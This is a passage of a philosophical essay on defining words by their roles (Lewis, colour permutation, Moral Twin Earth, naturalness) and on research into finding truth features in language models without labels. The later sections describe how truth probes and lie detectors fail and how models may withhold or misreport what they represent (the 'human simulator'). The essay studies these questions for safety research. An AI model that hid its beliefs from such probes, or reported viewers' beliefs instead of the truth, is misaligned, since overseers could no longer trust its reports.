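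We can invent a state called "schmain". George is in schmain when his brain is in the state that normally goes with hunger, and everyone else is in schmain when their brain is in the state that normally goes with pain. Since George is one person among billions, schmain has the same typical causes and effects as pain, so it fills the role of pain just as well. If "pain" named schmain, George would be in pain whenever he was hungry.

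Elliott concludes that on Lewis's definitions we could interpret anyone as having almost any consistent set of beliefs, desires and sensations. If a machine counted everything that fit the roles, it could never answer whether George was in pain, even if he had just broken a leg, because he would be in pain on some interpretations and not on others.

Elliott thinks this shows that we need to refine the definitions, not that it refutes Lewis's approach. One remedy he considers is to prefer natural properties to miscellaneous ones such as schmain. So we can use the rule for answers only after we have ruled out the bizarre candidates.

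Pain and schmain fit the same role equally well, whereas rest mass and relativistic mass each fit a different part of an imperfect theory. Better evidence about what Newtonians cared about might in principle favour one kind of mass, but no evidence about what pain typically does would favour pain over schmain.

### Swapping the colours

Some sets of words have several realizations because the platitudes about them are symmetrical. Michael Smith called this the permutation problem in *The Moral Problem* (1994), with colour words as his main example. Suppose we define colour words only by how the colours relate to one another. Painters arrange red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple in a circle, where neighbours are similar and opposites contrast most strongly. Our platitudes might be that red is similar to orange and purple, contrasts most with green, and so on for the other colours.

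Suppose we move every word one step along, so that "red" names orange, "orange" names yellow, and finally "purple" names red. Every platitude is still true. We can rotate the words to six positions and reverse their direction, so $6 \times 2 = 12$ ways of assigning the words to the colours keep every platitude true. For each of the six colours, "red" names that colour in two of these assignments.

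If a machine followed the rule with these twelve realizations, it could say that red contrasts with green, because this is true in all of them. But the definitions would capture only how the colours relate to each other, not which colour each word names, so the machine couldn't say whether ripe tomatoes are red. That would be true in two realizations and false in the other ten.

Shared examples break the symmetry. If we add "Ripe tomatoes are red", only two of the twelve assignments remain: the intended one and its mirror image, in which yellow swaps with blue and orange with purple. Adding "Lemons are yellow" then rules out the mirror image, but adding "Grass is green" doesn't, because green stays in the same place in both. Two examples are therefore enough if their colours aren't opposite.

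Using examples has two drawbacks. The definition of "red" now depends on particular things, so people who have never seen a tomato need a different definition, as Lewis's football followers did. The machine also has to find tomatoes in its model before it can work out which colour "red" names. It can identify them by their shape, seeds and chemistry, but it can't use the fact that they are red.

We could instead define each colour together with the sensation it tends to cause, as Lewis suggests, so that neither definition has to come first. This alone wouldn't break the symmetry, because we could swap the sensations along with the colours and it would still be true that each colour causes its own sensation. Lewis says that causing the sensation is only part of the role, so other platitudes have to break the symmetry.

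Each of us could instead fix the meaning of "red" by pointing inwardly to a sensation. But nobody can show that sensation to anyone else, and a machine would have to find it in the speaker. This is partly why Chalmers and Jackson added a clause about conscious experience to their complete description of the world.

The words "hot" and "cold" would have the same problem if we used only some of the platitudes about tea. The negative of temperature, like temperature itself, becomes equal in things left touching and doesn't change when we pour two equally hot cups together. Those platitudes alone would let "hot" name coldness. Only the platitudes about burns and thermometers, which link the words to things outside the pair, show which word means which.

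### What moral words are defined by

Smith worried that moral words might have a permutation problem too, since we explain many of them through one another. What we ought to do is what is right, what is wrong is what we ought not to do, and so on. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, avoid this by including beliefs that connect morality to other things. They define moral words by their roles in our shared moral beliefs, which they call folk morality, and divide these beliefs into three kinds:

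- **Input clauses** go from ordinary descriptions to moral ones. For example, killing is typically wrong.
- **Internal role clauses** connect moral words with one another. Many people accept, for example, that the best available option is always permissible.
- **Output clauses** connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who believe that they ought to stop eating meat, for example, tend to become vegetarians.

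If we swapped "right" and "wrong" throughout, the input clauses would imply that killing is typically right, and the output clauses would imply that people tend to do what they believe is wrong. These clauses therefore distinguish right from wrong, as tomatoes and lemons distinguish red from yellow.

Jackson and Pettit turn these beliefs into a definition. Let $T$ be folk morality with variables in place of its moral words, and let $x_i$ be the variable that replaces "rightness". Then

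$$y \text{ is right} \;\leftrightarrow\; \exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n \,\big(y \text{ has } x_i \wedge T[x_1, \dots, x_n]\big)$$

Under this definition, an act is right if it has a property that fills the rightness place in folk morality. Lewis's definitions require exactly one list of things to fit the theory, but this definition has no such requirement. If two properties filled the place, an act with either of them would be right.

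People already use some words this way. "Jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and a jeweller who calls a nephrite bracelet jade is correct. Doing the same with moral words could cause trouble. Suppose folk morality had two realizations, one in which right acts are those with the best results and another in which they are those that fulfil certain duties. A lie that saved a life might be right in the first and wrong in the second. The definition as it stands would then make the lie both right and wrong, although nothing is both in either realization alone.

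### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined two communities with different moral theories. *Moral Kombat*, by Elliott and Isserow, describes the version that Horgan and Timmons used in 2009 against definitions like Jackson's. People on Earth have a folk morality that is essentially about consequences. People on Moral Twin Earth have one that is more about duties, although the two overlap a good deal. Both communities use "right" and "good" when they discuss people's well-being. They usually act on their judgements about what is right and treat them as especially important. Now someone from Earth says, "Giving to charity is obligatory," and someone from Twin Earth denies it.

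Horgan and Timmons argue as follows:

1. If moral words get their meaning from folk morality, "obligatory" names one property on Earth and a different one on Moral Twin Earth.
2. In that case, both speakers could be right, and they are talking past each other.
3. But they really do disagree.
4. So moral words don't get their meaning from folk morality.

They also object that on this account the two communities couldn't share moral concepts, or even understand each other. This objection seems weak if we define the words as Lewis does, because each definition uses only O-terms. If the two communities share those, a visitor from Earth could learn what "obligatory" means on Twin Earth the way the guests learned who X was.

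The example is convincing because it differs from Putnam's story about water. If people on his Twin Earth say "Water is XYZ" and we say "Water is H2O", most of us readily conclude that we are talking about different liquids. We are much less willing to conclude that two groups are talking about different things when they say "right" and "wrong".

Jackson and Pettit give two replies to the question of how people who disagree so much about morality can mean the same thing by their words, and both apply here. The hopeful reply is that careful reflection will bring people to substantial agreement. They point out that philosophers argue as if they expect this. Defenders of utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever produces the most happiness overall, try to explain away cases in which it seems to recommend something terrible, such as punishing an innocent person. Jackson and Pettit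 say these defenders would win the debate if they succeeded in every case. If both planets would reach the same mature morality in this way, their moral words would already name the same property, and the argument would fail at step 1. But Horgan and Timmons could stipulate that the planets never converge.

The pessimistic reply is to accept that there may be several consistent moral theories, similar in many ways, and that some apparent disagreements are only about words. Jackson and Pettit admit that this is a real drawback, but argue that every theory of moral language shares it. On any theory, it takes fieldwork to find out whether "moralno dobro" in Croatian means the same as "morally good", and the answer could be no. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that several other critics also recommend accepting that the two speakers don't disagree. Diversity may be common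 on our own planet too. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) grants that ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he imagined thirty years earlier, when he thought that philosophers with rival definitions must be wrong about their own concepts.

Elliott and Isserow instead reject step 2. They separate a disagreement, in which two people's beliefs conflict, from a dispute, which is what they say to each other. Suppose a visitor insists it is fine to torture puppies, but in the visitor's language "torture" means "play with". This dispute is only about words. But if a visitor says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and uses "conscious" to mean "able to speak", the dispute is still real, because the visitor thinks it is fine to torture people.

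They argue that the dispute about charity is like the one about conscious beings. The speaker from Earth presumably believes that there are weighty reasons beyond self-interest to give to charity, and that people who don't give are usually ignoring their strongest reasons. The speaker from Moral Twin Earth presumably denies this. Their beliefs conflict even if "obligatory" means something different to each of them.

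This explains why the two seem to disagree without assuming that their words share a meaning, and I think it is the most convincing reply.

It does rely on both speakers meaning the same thing by "reason". A critic could imagine another planet where something different fills the role of "reason" as well, and the argument would start again.

Another reply is that the two moral codes might meet the same basic human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, one through acts with good consequences and the other through acts that keep to duties. Similarly, people in the Americas once lived on potatoes, corn and quinoa, and people in Southeast Asia on rice, fish and greens, and both diets met the same nutritional needs. On this view, "right" would name whatever serves those basic human needs on both planets. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* objects that the two codes might serve them equally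 well. The communities would then still give different verdicts on particular acts even if they knew all the facts, and two things would again fit the role of "right".

### One machine and many askers

Suppose people on both planets ask the same machine whether it is right to lie to save a life. The machine's model contains both properties. If it answers each person by their own community's definition, it might say yes to the person from Earth and no to the person from Moral Twin Earth. Each answer would be true as its asker understood the question, but if the two compared answers, they would think the machine had contradicted itself. If it used one definition for everybody, it would give the people from one planet an answer to a question they hadn't asked.

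It is better to treat the communities' definitions as readings and apply the rule to everyone who will see the answer. Because the two moralities overlap, many questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, will get the same answer on both readings. For the others, the machine can describe the act in words both communities share, for example by saying who would be deceived and who would live, and state what each community's definition implies.

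The machine can also help people find out whether they really disagree, by replacing the disputed word with each speaker's definition and checking whether their beliefs still conflict. In the puppy example, the disagreement ends once everyone knows that "torture" meant "play with". In the charity example, the speakers still disagree about what people have most reason to do, and the machine should tell them so. It may not be able to tell them who is right, because its model may contain nothing that clearly fills the role of "strongest reason", as may also be true of "fair".

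When only one person will read an answer, it is usually enough to use terms as that person does. But people copy answers into textbooks, contracts and databases, where others will read them with different definitions in mind. A machine that reports a particle's mass for such a purpose should therefore write "rest mass", even if the physicist who asked would always mean that by "mass".

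## A test case: searching language models for truth

The word "true" has a shorter and less disputed role than "mass" or "right". A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used these two platitudes to search language models for a feature that tracks truth. With such a feature, we could ask a model a yes/no question and read the answer from its internal activity, even if its written answer was wrong.

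The search used no correct answers to learn from, because a probe trained on people's answers may copy their mistakes, as the human simulator does. In Hänni's framework, the two platitudes define the role, and the network's features are the candidates for filling it.

### Two platitudes as a loss

The method, contrast-consistent search, starts from a list of yes/no questions and has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that one text is true and the other false.
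2. Run both texts through the model and record its activity at the end of each, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" lists from each "Yes" list, and do the same for the "No" lists. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
4. Train a probe that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1.

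The value should be the probability that the text is true. Call it $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of two terms as small as possible, on average over the questions:

$$L = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two values add up to 1, and the confidence term is small when at least one of them is near 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The loss is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. Both terms are necessary. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have a consistency term of zero but a confidence term of 0.25, and a probe that gave 0 to everything would have a confidence term of zero but a consistency term of 1. To answer a question, we average $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$,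 which gives 0.85 in this example, and answer yes if the result is above 0.5.

Neither term distinguishes truth from falsehood. If we exchange $p^+$ and $p^-$ for every question, the loss stays the same, so the probe might give high values to false statements. "Hot" and "cold" had the same problem when we left out burns and thermometers. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways round and reported the better result. They add that conjunctions could settle the matter without labels, because one false part makes "A and B" false, but one true part isn't enough to make it true. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024), which builds on their method, uses an extra training procedure to break the symmetry.

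### What the search found in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models of the time on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the topic of a text and picking the likelier cause of an event. The models answered 67.2% of questions correctly on average when asked directly, after an adjustment for models that favoured one answer. The search gave 71.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. The averages exclude T0, one of the six models, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

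A gain of four points is small, and other results are more direct evidence of whether the probe had found truth. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews was right 71.8% of the time on average across the datasets, so it wasn't just picking up something peculiar to reviews. Burns and colleagues also tried to induce wrong answers by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the search on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like knowledge that the model had but didn't report. However, a series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have confused UnifiedQA more than the wrong answers did.

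Later work found three ways such a search can fail. The role can specify so little that many features fit it. The network can represent truth, but another feature that fits the role can be more prominent. The search can also find a feature that tracks what some speaker believes rather than what the model itself represents as true.

### A role that almost anything fills

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the two platitudes can't single out truth. A probe can satisfy both by tracking a property that has nothing to do with the answers, such as whether the question is about an animal. It gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if the question is about an animal, and the reverse if it isn't.

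| Question | Right answer | About an animal? | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | $(1 - 1)^2 = 0$ | $\min\{1, 0\}^2 = 0$ |
| Are spiders insects? | no | yes | 1 | 0 | $(1 - 1)^2 = 0$ | $\min\{1, 0\}^2 = 0$ |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | no | 0 | 1 | $(0 - 0)^2 = 0$ | $\min\{0, 1\}^2 = 0$ |
| Is 7 an even number? | no | no | 0 | 1 | $(0 - 0)^2 = 0$ | $\min\{0, 1\}^2 = 0$ |

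The loss is zero, the lowest possible, although the probe is wrong about spiders and Paris. The loss is also zero for any other yes/no property. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The consistency term is then $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = (h - h)^2 = 0$. The confidence term is also zero, because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is 0. There are $2^4 = 16$ ways to answer four yes/no questions. All of them have zero loss, but only one answers every question correctly.

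The problem remains for real probes, which never give exactly 0 or 1. Farquhar and colleagues show that we can replace any probe's value $p$ with $1 - p$ on whichever questions we like without changing the loss, provided we first correct a slight bias toward low values in the confidence term. Newman's objection to Russell applies here almost unchanged, because the role specifies only how a statement's value relates to the value of its negation.

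The proof shows that rival probes exist, but a weighted sum of the network's numbers may be unable to produce most of them, and training may not find the rest. So if a search does find truth, something besides the platitudes must have guided it. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by training probes with one term of the loss removed, on five datasets where the full method works well. The probes were right 81% to 100% of the time with only the confidence term, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. Schouten and Bloem explain that the confidence term draws the probe toward directions in which the network's activity varies most. In 2022, a simpler method, which takes the direction of greatest variation between the two texts of each pair, did nearly as well as the full search (70.1% against 71.2%).

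An obvious repair is to add platitudes. Hänni and colleagues proposed that the feature should obey other rules of logic besides negation. For example, "A", "if A then B" and "not B" can't all be true, so the product of their values should be close to zero. They also proposed treating the values as probabilities and requiring them to be coherent. They hadn't tested these proposals when they made them.

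More logical constraints would exclude the animal property. "Cats are mammals and Paris is in France" is about an animal, so it would get the value 1, although one of its parts gets 0. But logic doesn't settle which simple statements are true. Someone who believes that spiders are insects and that Paris is in Spain can be consistent, and we can extend each of the sixteen sets of answers to compound statements without contradiction. Richer constraints therefore remove features that don't resemble a set of beliefs but leave those that track somebody's beliefs.

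They may also be too strict for a network to satisfy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) discusses earlier evidence that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and suggests that this depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models' probabilities obey the law of total probability, which requires the probability of A to equal the sum of the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B". Performance varied about 4.5-fold across the models, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the answer was wrong. So even in the best current models, we should expect the feature we are looking for to be a near-realization, filling a strict role only approximately. Natural language adds another difficulty. Hänni notes that "Suppose the present King of France is bald" could introduce a condition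 or simply an assertion, and it isn't clear which reading a language model uses.

### When another feature is more prominent

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of half the film reviews in a set and "Shed" to the rest, at random. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. Without the extra words, the unsupervised methods were good at judging whether a review was positive. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance, because the methods had learned to detect which word had been added. The results of contrast-consistent search depended on the starting point, but a substantial number of its probes identified the extra word every time. The network still represented the sentiment of the reviews, and a probe trained on correct answers could find it.

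Both texts in a pair end with the same extra word, but the word could still mislead a probe that compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a network may have a feature for a combination of words. Suppose a feature is on for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and off otherwise. Like truth, it differs between the two texts in every pair. It is 1 for the positive text and 0 for the negative text of every banana review, and the reverse for every shed review, so it has zero loss, like the animal property.

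Their repair changes the third step of the method. They average the two lists of numbers in each pair and sort the pairs into groups with similar averages. Truth should cancel out in the average, because one text in each pair is true and the other false, but the extra word should not, so the banana pairs and the shed pairs should fall into different groups. They then subtract the averages separately within each group, which removes whatever is constant in that group, including the effect of the extra word. On the film reviews with random words, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77% in the model Mistral-7B. A probe trained on correct answers reached 94%.

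The same problem can arise when nobody deliberately adds a distraction. Schouten and Bloem examined a dataset of questions about causes and effects, on which contrast-consistent search was right only 59% of the time on average. The direction that best fitted the pattern tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant. For instance, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious" after "The host served dinner to his guests". The second-best-fitting direction tracked the right answers and was correct 70% of the time.

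Schouten and Bloem found these directions by solving directly for all the directions that fit and ranking them. Contrast-consistent search tends to work reliably when one direction fits far better than the rest, but its accuracy varies with the starting point when several fit about equally well. Researchers can therefore use the ranking to check whether a role has a single occupant in the network, as Lewis's definitions require, but they still have to find out what the best-fitting direction tracks.

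### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dropped the probe and relied on a language model's ability to spot a pattern. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a whole set of claims as true or false, and aims for labels that predict one another. If $D$ is the set of claims $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$, the method looks for the labels with the highest score

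$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}\big) - I(D)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to one label after reading the others, $I(D)$ counts logical conflicts, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. If we labelled a long list of claims by tossing a coin, the model couldn't predict any label from the rest. If we labelled them correctly, it could. Labelling everything "true" would also be perfectly predictable, so the score loses a point for each conflict, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true.

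Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. The method starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, though less and less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels, with these results:

| Task | Their method | Training on supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
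|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers that often rest on misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The supplied labels were correct answers in the first two tasks and ordinary people's judgements in the last. Wen and colleagues thought at first that the results were too good to be true. They reran the method on files that didn't contain the correct answers, and one of them reproduced the findings with different code and a different model. They also tried a task that people do badly, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time and the method about 80%, which matched the accuracy of training on correct answers. The search for latent knowledge was meant to produce results of this kind.

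Logic again contributed little. Without the count of conflicts, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, although on the choice between replies the method nearly always gave every item the same label. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another tend to be accurate. Such labels have a short description, given everything the model has learned from text, so maximising coherence amounts to choosing the simplest labelling, as measured by the model. If this is right, the method should work well only when truth is the simplest pattern in the data.

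Wen and colleagues tested the method on an imagined person who likes poems about the sun. They asked it which of two poems was better, where the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, since nothing in the word "better" suggests the sun. A shared role alone is therefore not enough when a person's use of a word departs from common beliefs. The machine also needs examples from that person, as it needed Essendon's stripe or a ripe tomato to find red.

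Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods on harder data. They didn't run the method of Wen and colleagues itself, but a cheaper relative of similar accuracy, in which a model repeatedly relabels the claims using its previous labels as examples. They also included contrast-consistent search and a probe trained on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers, in the hope that it would carry over to harder questions. The models were versions of Llama 3.1. No method did well throughout:

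- **Distractions.** When the text mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually cost less than five points, and a change of tense less than two. Asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead.
- **Lopsided data.** When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, the methods that learned from them were poor at recognising malicious ones. The best ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one at most 75% of the time. The probe trained on number comparisons managed 87% with the larger model, but only 67% with the smaller one.
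- **Questions without answers.** The data mixed maths solutions with political opinions. A good method would give the opinions middling scores, but all of them were nearly as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

The last result matters for words like "fair", because a method that is equally confident about everything won't show when nothing fits the role. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining unlabelled data with easy labelled examples. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. They worry most that the methods could fail without anyone noticing. The methods are useful where nobody knows the right answers, so nobody there can check whether a method has found truth or politics.

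### Whose beliefs the feature tracks

A distraction like "Banana" is easy to recognise once we look for it, but another person's beliefs resemble truth much more closely. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by inventing an expert, Alice, and adding either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each film review at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. A model trained to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only after several sentences repeated Alice's view. Laurito and colleagues raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on such reviews from 56% to 77% by doing the subtraction in groups.

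Neither result proves that the feature represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature might only have tracked whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

They therefore tried a version in which the text didn't state Alice's opinion. Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. The model saw three examples of this, and the probes had to classify a new text. Almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in three other models, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the proof or the random words.

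Changes of wording provide better evidence. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims, many of which reflect common misconceptions. Contrast-consistent search was right 66% of the time with a plain question, and 76% of the time when the text presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. A probe trained on correct answers was right 81% of the time with either wording. The information was equally available in both cases, but the result of the unsupervised search depended on who was supposed to be speaking. Subtracting in groups made almost no difference here. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) likewise found that the directions probes use for truth are sensitive to the text before a statement.

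Farquhar and colleagues expect such problems to persist however many consistency conditions we add. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. Burns suggests that there may be only a few such features, so we could list them and pick out the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because networks can represent a great many features. The human simulator, a reporter that gives a viewer's beliefs about the SmartVault, is the extreme case. It can assign 1 to "the diamond is safe" and 0 to its negation, obey every law of logic and give answers that predict one another, so consistency can't distinguish it from the direct translator.

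The method of finding labels that predict one another directly supports this. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied it to personas with different values, including some representing particular countries. Without any labels from people, it did about as well on opinion survey questions as training on the personas' actual answers (71.7% against 71.2%). This is useful for learning what people in Turkey or Jordan think, but it also means that a coherent set of labels can accurately describe one person's outlook. Other parts of an outlook besides values, such as factual beliefs, can be coherent too.

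Networks may nevertheless represent at least some information about who believes what separately from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looked at false statements that people in some past era believed. A probe that separated these from other false statements used a direction almost unrelated to the one for truth. The paper warns, though, that its truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds instead of what the model believes.

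We also need to specify what it means for a model to hold something true. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that in conversations with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the reading of a truth probe moved with whichever answer the model kept. If a user's objection can change that reading, different things may fill the role of "what the model believes" at different points in a conversation. For capable models, the simplest approach may be to ask the model directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about a case from many of its responses. In the best models, the answer to a single question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of that inferred belief, but in weak models it was much less predictive. A model that consistently acted on what its users would believe could also pass this test, so the test can't rule out a human simulator.

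*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes a more exact definition. A model's default belief is the answer its ordinary assistant persona consistently gives when it has no incentive to lie. The paper checks for consistency by asking each question five times, then tests whether probes can still recover the default belief while the model plays a character who denies the facts. It tests eight existing probes and a new one, trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with the model's instructions. In effect, this training adds the platitude, missing from contrast-consistent search, that a statement doesn't become false because somebody tells you to deny it. The test discards every question the assistant usually gets wrong, so it covers only facts that people can already check.

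## Using naturalness to choose between candidates

Choosing the candidate that fits the most platitudes can give the wrong answer, even for an ordinary word like "lightning". An electrical discharge between cloud and ground fits all five platitudes in our earlier list except the last, that lightning never strikes the same place twice. Suppose we call such a discharge a "first strike" if it hits a place no earlier discharge has hit. First strikes are just as bright and loud, come from the same clouds and also burn trees, and by definition no two of them hit the same place, so they fit all five platitudes.

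First strikes therefore fit all five platitudes, one more than the discharge does. A machine that went by fit alone would always answer no if asked whether lightning had hit the church spire again last night.

### Lewis on what words are apt to name

Lewis's remedy, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), is that reference depends partly on how people use a word and partly on how eligible a thing is to be referred to. More natural things are more eligible. A natural property marks a real similarity between the things that have it. Being a club or a tub or a pub doesn't make things alike, and Lewis calls this property an "unnatural gerrymander". Dorr and Hawthorne say in *Naturalness* that Lewis would count being negatively charged as much more natural than being negatively charged or part of a spoon.

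Lewis thought that physics discovers the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. A definition of "puddle" in terms of particles would be enormously long, and a definition of "puddle or pencil" would be even longer. To define a first strike, we have to define a discharge and then add a clause about the history of the place it hits, so the discharge is more natural. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis held that the best interpretation of our words balances fit with eligibility, which depends on naturalness. The discharge satisfies one fewer platitude than the first strike but is much more natural.

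He needed this rule to answer an argument by Hilary Putnam. The Ramsey-Lewis method defines new words with old ones, but suppose we tried to fix the meanings of all our words together, requiring only that our beliefs come out true. We could then let "the tea" name the spoon and "the spoon" name the tea, and let every other word apply to the tea exactly when it used to apply to the spoon, and vice versa. "Hot" would now apply to the cold spoon, and "The tea is hot" would still be true. Every other sentence would also keep its truth value, so requiring our beliefs to be true wouldn't rule out these swapped meanings.

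On Lewis's account, the swapped reading fails because its "hot" names a less natural property, that of being either the spoon or a hot thing other than the tea. Putnam could reply that we can reinterpret the word "natural" like any other. Lewis answers that naturalness is a condition on the interpretation itself, not another belief the interpretation has to make true, so it applies whether or not anyone has heard of it.

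### Is there a measure, and do words work this way?

The rule helps only if something other than our way of talking determines what is natural. People with a short word for first strikes might think our word "lightning" lumps together first strikes and repeats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, some philosophers think the whole ranking reflects human concerns rather than a feature of the world. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, which shares its title with Lewis's article, stresses that Lewis's solution requires classes of things to be real and to divide into arbitrary and natural ones.

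Lewis replies that definitions have to start from the properties in physics, so a community can't make something natural by giving it a short name. He also uses naturalness to explain other things, such as similarity and laws of nature, which gives us ways to judge it that don't depend on what words mean. He adds that any feature finite creatures like us can name must be simple in some way, though the simplicity may be hard to see. He compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape defined by a very short rule. Philosophers who dislike perfectly natural properties may still be able to use the approach, since *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes versions of several of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, that do without them.

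Even if we can measure naturalness, the most natural candidate may not be what people mean. Botanists group fruits by how they develop, so they count bananas, but not strawberries, as berries. But a customer who asks whether a dessert contains berries is asking about strawberries too. Lewis can say that the botanists' grouping fits the customer's use too badly, but he doesn't say how much fit we should give up for a given gain in naturalness.

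Williams (2007) argues that Lewis's preference for eligible referents follows from his general account of simplicity, and that if the world is complex enough and our language simple enough, our words would definitely refer to the wrong things. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* replies that Lewis's theory, correctly interpreted, escapes this objection. It argues that Lewis never held that meaning is simply use plus naturalness, and that this formula is at best a fallible rule of thumb.

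A rule of thumb is good enough for a machine that answers questions. The rule only needs to usually exclude first strikes, and we can test the machine's choices on cases where we know what people mean.

### Features that a network has a use for

Hänni suggests searching only among the features that a network has learned because they are useful, which gives a machine version of Lewis's rule. We don't have to rank properties by their definitions in physics, because training has already selected some of them. A network that predicts fires and noise during storms benefits from a feature that tracks discharges. A second strike on the spire is just as loud as the first, so a feature that tracks only first strikes would help little and would probably never become a candidate.

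However, which concepts are useful depends on the task. The most prominent feature in a network may track something the person asking doesn't care about, as it did when researchers added random words to film reviews. A network that plans repairs for an electricity company might sort electrical discharges by which power line they cut and have no single feature for lightning. The concepts that are natural for a machine will match those that are natural for us only if the world leads both to the same concepts, or if we train the machine on things that matter to us.

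### The dispute over natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts if they learn about the same world. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, expects it to hold. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he suggests that most of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky come from their different views of this hypothesis. He bases this on Yudkowsky's description of an AI's thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

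Wentworth says that if Yudkowsky were right, then in the extreme case a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the system. The machine couldn't follow instructions as we meant them, and studying its insides would give us only rough correlations that fail in new situations. Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. The more realistic worry is that translations exist but are so long that getting one right would take great precision. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have fairly short translations. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10–20%.

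Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the line Wentworth had quoted. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". A machine that finds nothing difficult might sort problems by which methods work on them, and have no general notion of ease. He thinks human values are heavily reflective too.

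Another participant in the discussion answered that a system that predicts people well will need to represent what they value, because their values affect what they do. Wentworth has since made a similar point about the concept "easy for a human to understand", though he expects a machine would use it quite differently from us.

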